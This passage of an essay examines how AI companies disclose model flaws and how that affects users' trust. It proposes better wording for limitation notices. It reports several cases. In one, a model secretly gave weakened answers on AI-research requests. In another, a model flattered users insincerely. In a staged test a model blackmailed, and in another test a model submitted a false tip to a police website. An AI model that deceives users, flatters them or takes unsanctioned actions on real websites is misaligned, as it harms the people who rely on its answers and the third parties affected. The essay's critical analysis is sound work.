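Other critics objected to the company's motives or worried about the policy's effects. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify behaving like monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared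 that the policy would hold back medical research that depends on AI.

Not every commentator was hostile. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using the model to develop advanced AI. Goldman mentions that the business professor Ethan Mollick and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy praised the model without criticising the policy, although Karpathy had recently joined Anthropic.

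Most of these critics work in AI, and Lambert was the sort of user the restriction might affect. Their objections are informed, but the critics aren't a representative sample of Claude users. A teacher, for example, would almost certainly never have triggered the restriction. It could still affect her view of the company, since a developer that would secretly weaken one kind of answer might weaken others.

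In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Silent Sabotage Mode*, a programmer who had paid for AI subscriptions since 2023 described how the disclosure affected his experience. He wrote that he had tried Fable on a machine-learning project and found it no better than Opus 4.8. He was planning to try again the next day, in case he was using it wrongly, when he read about the hidden restriction.

He now had another possible explanation for the disappointing answers, though it was probably wrong. Suppose 20% of Fable's ordinary answers would disappoint him, and all deliberately weakened ones would. If the restriction affected 0.03% of his requests, Anthropic's estimate for all traffic, only about 0.15% of his disappointing answers would be deliberately weakened. Even if his kind of work raised the affected share to 1%, that figure would be about 5%.

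So he should have gone on thinking that Fable was less impressive than he had hoped. But he couldn't check, and the same doubt would have come back with every poor answer on the project. When a card discloses an ordinary limitation, such as being bad at chip design, users know which answers to doubt. This card instead told users that the company might be making some answers worse and would never tell them which.

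Anthropic gave way almost immediately, apologising and saying that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In the explanation that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, while blocking very few harmless requests by mistake.

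Under the revised policy, Anthropic sends the affected requests to an Opus model and notifies people who use its apps. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. The company warned that after the change, users might see more harmless requests blocked while it improved the filters. A user in Lambert's position might face more interruptions, but he would know which answers to discount.

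Lambert welcomed the quick change. In a note added to his post on 11 June, he said it dealt with a key concern but didn't fully address "the trust that has been broken". His original post had asked why Anthropic didn't use a visible filter for AI research, as it did for biology, and making that change restored only part of his trust. This is one researcher's opinion, written within days of the apology, and he may have changed his mind since.

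The critics' concern may also have begun before the June card. Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in 2026 that changes Anthropic had quietly introduced to Claude Code, its programming tool, made it worse. For someone who remembered that, the June card was a second example of the same behaviour, which should lower trust in the company's openness more than an isolated example would.

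Anthropic could presumably have left the restriction out of the card, and because it affected so little traffic, outsiders might not have discovered it for a long time. Publishing it brought the company a few very bad days, but it also led to a better policy before most customers had used the model much. An existing user can reasonably consider both that Anthropic was willing to mislead some customers about individual answers and that it published the policy that allowed it to.

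### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026 raised the question of timing. On 18 July, during a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the model told a Philadelphia police website that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website's records showed that the tip was marked as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days after the event. CBS News (2026) reported the story while the company was still planning to publish its own account, and Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, stressed that the police hadn't heard about the tip for months. Anthropic's account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations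 and internal use* (2026), appeared on 9 October. It described several kinds of unintended action on real websites, said that they had had "minimal real-world impact", and withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. Anthropic was also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The delay could mean that Anthropic found the tip only in October, which would be a weakness in its monitoring, or that it knew in July and said nothing, which would be a failure of honesty. Users need to know which it was to decide whether to trust the company's next report.

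### Why changes in use are hard to interpret

Even perfect data on whether people used ChatGPT or Claude less after each disclosure would be hard to interpret, because each disclosure came with something else that could change how much people used the product.

Claude Opus 4 is the simplest example. Anthropic published the system card on the day it released a better model, and better models attract users. Suppose the new model alone would have raised use by 20%, but the news about blackmail drove away 5% of the users Anthropic would otherwise have had. Use would still rise by 14% (1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14), and someone looking only at the total might conclude that the disclosure had done no harm, or even that people had rewarded the company's openness.

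OpenAI removed the flattering version of GPT-4o before it published the full explanation. If use fell in early May, people could have been reacting to the flattery, to news stories about it, to its removal, or to the explanation. If use rose, some people who disliked the update might have come back because the old version had returned.

Usage data for Fable 5 would be almost useless for measuring trust. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, and the company disabled both models for everyone to comply, according to its statement on Willison's blog (2026). McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that access returned on 1 July with new safeguards and other changes. A graph of Fable's use in June would therefore show a steep fall that had nothing to do with lost trust.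 Anthropic's other models remained available throughout, so their use may well have risen as Fable's customers moved to them.

A real effect could also be too small to see. OpenAI said in its first account that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 1% of them read about the sycophancy problem and a tenth of those readers quit as a result, ChatGPT would lose 500,000 users. That is only 0.1% of the total, and the drop in use during a school holiday could easily hide it.

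Usage doesn't measure trust, either. The teacher might ask ChatGPT as many questions as before but check more of the answers, and a usage graph wouldn't show that improvement. She might also distrust a product and keep using it because her school has paid for it. Users' approval can mislead too. In OpenAI's own test, the users who tried the flattering update seemed to like it, so a company that judged its models by approval would have kept the version whose praise deserved less trust.

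Surveys would measure trust more directly, but comparing users who had heard of a disclosure with users who hadn't would raise a similar problem. People who read about system cards probably knew more about AI and held stronger opinions about the companies beforehand, so if they trusted Claude less than other users did, the disclosure might not be the reason. Surveying the same people before and after the disclosure would help, but their answers could still change because of a new model or another news story that week.

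A company could learn much more by showing a notice about a flaw to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves. OpenAI has already used much the same method to compare two versions of GPT-4o.

### Familiarity, honesty and who spoke first

The four disclosures differ in several ways that should affect trust.

| Disclosure | Had users met the flaw? | Competence or honesty? | Who told the public first? |
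|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes, though some may not have recognised it | Mainly competence, but the flaw made the model insincere | Users |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | No, it appeared in a staged test | The model's conduct, which the company reported openly | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Perhaps a few had, without being able to tell | The company's honesty | Anthropic, in a passage that critics then publicised |
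| Actions on real websites, 2026 | Probably not | The model's conduct, and possibly the company's delay | News outlets, shortly before Anthropic's report |

The table covers only four cases, and they differ in too many ways to show how much each difference mattered. For instance, GPT-4o and Fable 5 differ in every column, so comparing the reactions to them can't show whether people cared more about familiarity or honesty.

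Lambert's post allows a better comparison, because he judged two kinds of restriction in the same product on the same day. The visible ones were much more common. Anthropic's early data, which he quotes, showed that they affected fewer than 5% of sessions, while the hidden one affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. (Sessions and traffic aren't the same unit, but the difference is very large.) Lambert said that the visible restrictions could be frustrating but that Anthropic was entitled to impose them, and he called the hidden one damaging. He had a personal stake in the hidden restriction, which applied to AI research, and this may explain part of his anger, but he did ask for a visible version of it. For him, at least, concealment seems to have mattered more than how often a restriction applied.

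This fits the research on trust repair, in which people forgave a lack of competence more readily than a lack of honesty. The sycophancy case is harder to classify because a company and its users can see the same flaw differently. OpenAI described a training error, which is a matter of competence, but the error produced insincere praise, and the forum user called it manipulation.

Familiarity seems to have changed what people wanted from the disclosure. ChatGPT's users already knew about the flattery, so people complained that OpenAI's first account explained too little. The disappointed students in Kizilcec's study also wanted a reason, although they responded better to a short one than to all the figures. Claude's users had never encountered the blackmail and had to work out whether an alarming result had anything to do with them. More detail about how the model was trained wouldn't have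 helped them much with that.

Research on "stealing thunder" found that a company may earn credit for revealing a flaw first, but Anthropic got little credit in June 2026. It disclosed the restriction publicly on the day of the release, in a passage of the card that Goldman describes as buried and Willison as tucked away. Most people heard about the restriction from critics, who presented it as something they had found.

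## How to write a limitations section for people who already use the system

Developers who want existing users to act on a disclosure can't rely on critics to publicise it. They have to choose the wording and put it where users will see it. The research suggests five steps: naming the conditions in which the system fails, explaining the cause, saying what remains reliable, giving people a way to check, and placing the notice where the failure occurs. Researchers have tested some of this advice on people using AI, though rarely on people who had used the system for months. The rest comes from research on debunking and health warnings.

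### Naming the conditions of failure

The most direct test is an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They asked 225 online workers to classify 30 hotel reviews (as real or fake), satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system with 90% accuracy. The researchers had set the suggestions in advance so that they were right for 19 of 20 ordinary items, but for only two of five items in one difficult category and one of five in another. Some participants also saw a notice beside each difficult item, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

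The notices clearly helped in one of the six difficult categories, a pair of similar woodpeckers. People who saw only the suggestions often accepted the wrong bird, while people who also saw the notices did significantly better. Over all 30 items, people who saw the notices did better on the reviews and the birds than people working alone, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the suggestions. This is weaker support for specific warnings than the review by Blanchard and colleagues implied, although groups of about 25 people could easily be too small to detect a useful effect.

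The fake reviews show why stating an error rate may not be enough. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who reversed every suggestion marked as 20% accurate would have been right 80% of the time. Few people can have done this consistently, because the notices didn't significantly improve their accuracy on those reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to override the system. A notice should therefore tell people how often the system's answer is wrong and what to do with it.

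The notices had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the system or wanted to use it again. Trust did fall in a larger experiment, reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 500 American adults, most of whom already used chatbots fairly often. A control group of 116 read five health conversations with only the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer.

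People who had read the cards rated their trust in chatbots for health information at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 in the control group. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. The cards also lowered chatbots' standing relative to ordinary web search for medical questions and help with impairments, but not significantly for emotional companionship or advice on healthy living.

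However, the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot (3.85 out of 5, against 3.97 in the control group). People who did well on a two-question quiz about AI were more confident if they had read the cards. Those who did badly lost more trust without becoming more confident. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's decisions improved, so we don't know whether the lower trust was better calibrated. Participants also had to wait five seconds at each card and then answer questions about it, which you can't require of people reading a help page.

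The evidence from AI users only moderately favours naming the conditions under which a flaw appears. Google warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. This warning would be far more useful if Google named those domains.

### The cause, the unaffected tasks and a way to check

The advice to explain the cause comes mainly from debunking research, in which people gave up a false claim more readily when they had another explanation to replace it. The evidence from AI users is mixed. In the health experiment, some cards explained why chatbots make mistakes, such as that they generate probable text and can't always trace a source. These explanations had no significant effect on trust or confidence.

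But those cards described chatbots in general and didn't address any particular belief. A more specific explanation worked well in a study in Springer's dissertation, where 53 people saw how the E-meter scored the words they had just written. Afterwards, 52 of them understood that it rated each word separately and combined the ratings. A single sentence could address the teacher's theory about how much ChatGPT has read.

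A notice about one flaw should also list the tasks the flaw doesn't affect. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), which trained people by having them look for an AI system's errors, warns that showing users a system's weaknesses may make them focus on those weaknesses and rely on the system too little. In the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, confident errors in one subject also lowered bets in another. Nobody seems to have tested whether a sentence about unaffected tasks prevents this.

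In the classification experiment, people may have taken the absence of a notice as a sign that they could accept the answer. On ordinary fake-review items, people who saw notices beside the difficult ones scored about seven percentage points higher than people who saw no notices, judging by the published confidence intervals. The difference wasn't significant, and it was only about one point for satellite images, so this is only a hint. Reading missing notices this way would help if the developer had found all the serious weaknesses, but otherwise it would be dangerous.

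Standard advice in health communication is to tell people what they can do about a danger. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they included such advice. Without it, users find their own solutions. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, one person who had learned about hallucinations now used ChatGPT only as a supporting tool, and another had gone back to "normal 'googling'".

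People may also want to test the system themselves. When Springer interviewed 17 university advisers about software that predicted which students would drop out, the advisers began by looking up students they already knew well, deliberately choosing both strong and weak ones. The teacher could similarly give ChatGPT ten essays that she had watched pupils write by hand.

Such a test can expose a bad detector but can't show that one is safe. If ChatGPT wrongly attributed 20% of human essays to AI, a test of ten human essays would reveal at least one false accusation 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the rate were 5%, the test would reveal one only 40% of the time, and she might conclude that the verdicts were reliable. For this flaw, it is better to tell her not to use the verdicts as evidence.

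### Rewriting "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

The disclaimer "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" covers the teacher's problem with essays, but she has no reason to connect the two. OpenAI's help page contains the specific fact she needs. The table shows how to build a better notice from that fact, one change at a time. The new wording is only an example, and the effects are predictions.

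| Change | Wording or position | Effect on essay verdicts | Effect on lesson plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | Little change in trust or reliance | Little change |
| Name the condition | "ChatGPT can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a text. It may make up an answer." | Trust and reliance fall | Trust may fall slightly |
| Explain the cause | "It has learned from a great deal of writing, but that doesn't tell it who wrote this essay." | Trust is slower to recover | Some lost trust returns, because the cause applies only to authorship |
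| Say what is unaffected | "This problem doesn't affect lesson plans. Check those as usual." | No further change | Trust and reliance return to about their old level |
| Give a way to check | "Don't use the answer as evidence against a pupil. Ask to see earlier drafts." | Reliance falls further, even if trust doesn't | No change |
| Move the notice | Above the answer, whenever someone asks who wrote a text | Reliance falls among people who never open help pages | No change, because the notice doesn't appear there |

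The notice should come before the verdict because, as in the hiring experiment, a figure can sway people even when they don't trust it.

OpenAI should include the sentence about lesson plans only if its tests support it. If they don't, the sentence would be advertising the product in a section meant to warn users. Even if they do, the words "check those as usual" are important, because lesson plans can have faults too.

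OpenAI could test the notice by showing each version to a random group of existing users. If 40% of teachers who ask about an essay act on the verdict, and the new notice reduces this to 30%, a trial would need about 350 such teachers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. OpenAI can't see what happens in the classroom, so it would have to ask the teachers what they did.

Showing that the notice does no harm elsewhere would take a much bigger trial. If teachers normally use 90% of their lesson plans, OpenAI would need about 2,800 teachers per group, with one plan from each, to rule out a fall of more than two percentage points in that rate. A small trial that found "no significant effect" on lesson plans would therefore offer little reassurance.

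### Simple feedback first

The complete notice is about 60 words long, which is a lot to read before every answer about an essay. Springer and Whittaker suggest shortening such explanations through progressive disclosure, which designers have long used to keep advanced controls out of beginners' way. The E-meter would at first show only the gauge and a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" The first press would bring up one sentence, the second would highlight the most influential words, and later presses would reveal the remaining words and how the researchers built the model.

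Their proposal came from two studies. In the first, 74 people watched animations of the gauge-only E-meter and the version with highlighted words, using filler text in Latin so that they couldn't judge particular words. They expected the highlighted version to be more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average compared with 4.24 for the other. (The paper reports this as t = 5.452 and p = 0.022, which don't match. They do match if 5.452 is an F statistic, the square of t, so the p-value is probably right.)

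After using both versions, they no longer rated the one with highlighting as more accurate, and they had no overall preference for it. Thirteen people complained that the highlighting was distracting, although a standard questionnaire showed no difference in workload. Others noticed words the program had scored wrongly, which they could not have seen from the gauge alone.

Springer and Whittaker describe this as users withdrawing their earlier judgment that the highlighted version was more accurate. Both versions used the same calculation, so the users who withdrew that judgment were correcting a mistake. The original difference was also only a third of a point, and Springer and Whittaker didn't report testing whether it shrank significantly.

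In the second study's interviews with 12 students, some wanted less detail, such as only the "big emotionally heavy words". Another student had already seen every word's score but tried to press the button again, hoping for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does". The interviews show that no single level of detail suits everyone. But neither study compared progressive disclosure, which reveals detail step by step, with the alternatives, so it is a reasonable design idea that still needs testing.

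The best argument for starting simply is that too much early detail can stop a beginner from forming a usable mental model. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen describes an experiment by John Carroll in which beginners learned to type a letter on a "training wheels" system that blocked common error states. They learned faster and understood more than beginners on the full system, who spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from those errors.

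That experiment is a poor guide to hiding an AI system's flaws, though, because Carroll's beginners couldn't make the errors he had blocked. If OpenAI hides a warning about essays, ChatGPT still gives the teacher wrong verdicts, and she is less likely to recognise them.

The E-meter research also provides little evidence that showing detail early keeps users from forming a usable model of the system. In the interviews, only half of the students who started with the gauge alone worked out how the program operated, whereas almost everyone in the later study of 53 people did so with highlighting. Springer concluded from that study that systems should give explanations early, as well as when they surprise the user, which is hard to reconcile with hiding the explanation at first.

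Springer also points out two weaknesses of explanations that people must ask for. Users may think they understand a system when they don't, and users who are disappointed by it may give up on it without asking. The first weakness applies to the teacher, who is happy with ChatGPT's verdicts and so would never ask for an explanation.

Progressive disclosure is therefore a good way to present the cause of a flaw and the test results, but not the warning itself. The teacher could see "ChatGPT can't reliably tell whether AI wrote this. Don't use its answer as evidence against a pupil," followed by a link labelled "Why?" that opens the cause and the test results. Even if she never clicked the link, she would still see the warning, which could prevent a false accusation.

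### When people stop reading

Cabrera and colleagues recommend describing only failures that are common or have serious consequences. They base this on research into "alert fatigue", in which people who see constant alerts begin to ignore them. They didn't test the recommendation, and their participants saw just ten notices each.

The study of 53 E-meter users measured something close to habituation. While they wrote two pieces of text, the program paused six times to show the highlighted words, and they could look for as long as they liked. They looked longest the first time and generally spent less time at later pauses. They looked about 7% longer for each point of difference between the E-meter's rating and their own.

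Some of this decline was probably due to learning rather than neglect. Most people said the first viewing improved their understanding, while many said the later ones made no difference. A teacher who already knows that ChatGPT can't judge essays doesn't need to read the notice carefully every time, as long as she remembers it when a verdict confirms her suspicions. Reading time doesn't measure whether she remembers it. The session also lasted only about 17 minutes, so it can't show how people would treat a notice after six months.

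Showing a notice only where it applies should slow habituation. If the teacher makes 1,000 requests a year and 50 are about who wrote an essay, a notice on every answer would be irrelevant 95% of the time. If ChatGPT could recognise 90% of the authorship questions and mistook 2% of her other requests for them, she would see 45 relevant notices and 19 irrelevant ones, so about 70% would be relevant.

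She would also get five verdicts with no notice, and might trust those more because the warning was missing. OpenAI could flag more of them by broadening the filter, but that would also produce more irrelevant notices. How broad the filter should be depends on how much harm an unmarked verdict can do.

Each disclosed flaw adds another notice, so a developer also has to choose which flaws to disclose. Frequency and severity matter, as the classification researchers suggest, and so does whether users would notice the failure on their own.

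### Whether to hide a flaw to protect trust

Some developers may conclude that it is kinder to keep quiet about flaws. Some of the argument for this comes from Springer and Whittaker, who suggest that consumer products might hide some complexity to support users' confidence, since showing how an accurate system works can lower people's opinion of it. They also mention an application that falsely told people their stress levels were low, which seemed to help them.

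The strongest argument for withholding a known flaw is that disclosing it could leave users worse off. A teacher who overreacts to a warning about essays might stop using the chatbot for lesson plans, which was saving her hours, or switch to a worse chatbot whose developer had disclosed nothing. She would have a more accurate view of how the chatbot handles essays, but she would be worse off overall. If a company could reliably predict this, it would know that full disclosure would hurt the people it was meant to help.

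The strongest reply is that the company is badly placed to make that prediction, because it profits from users' trust and so has a reason to see any loss of it as an overreaction. The teacher can't correct the company's mistake, because she rarely learns whether a verdict was wrong. The pupil she accuses may never have agreed to the system's use. And if people find out that the company kept quiet about a flaw, they will start to see the flaw as a sign of dishonesty rather than a lack of competence.

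Springer and Whittaker consider it imperative to draw users' attention to errors when the consequences are severe, and they think designers need to expose and counteract users' false assumptions about an algorithm. In their study, a wrong mood rating did participants almost no harm. But a wrong verdict on an essay may barely affect the teacher who uses the system while seriously harming the pupil, so developers have to consider harm to people who don't use the system themselves.

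It also helps to separate complexity from flaws. The E-meter's score for "I" was correct but confusing, so a user could do without it. The teacher needs to know that the verdicts are unreliable, because knowing would change what she does.

The warning is meant to lower trust in the verdicts, so expecting that effect is no reason to withhold it. Losing trust in the lesson plans would be harmful, but a developer can reduce that loss with better wording. For example, suppose a vague, alarming notice leads the teacher to give up four essay verdicts a month and also ten lesson-planning requests, each of which would have saved her ten minutes. If one verdict in 20 would have led to a false accusation, then over five months she avoids one false accusation on average and loses about eight hours. If a more specific notice still leads her to give up the verdicts but only one planning request a month,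 she loses 50 minutes over the same period. Many teachers would accept either loss of time to avoid accusing an innocent pupil, but a teacher who doesn't know about the flaw can't make that choice.
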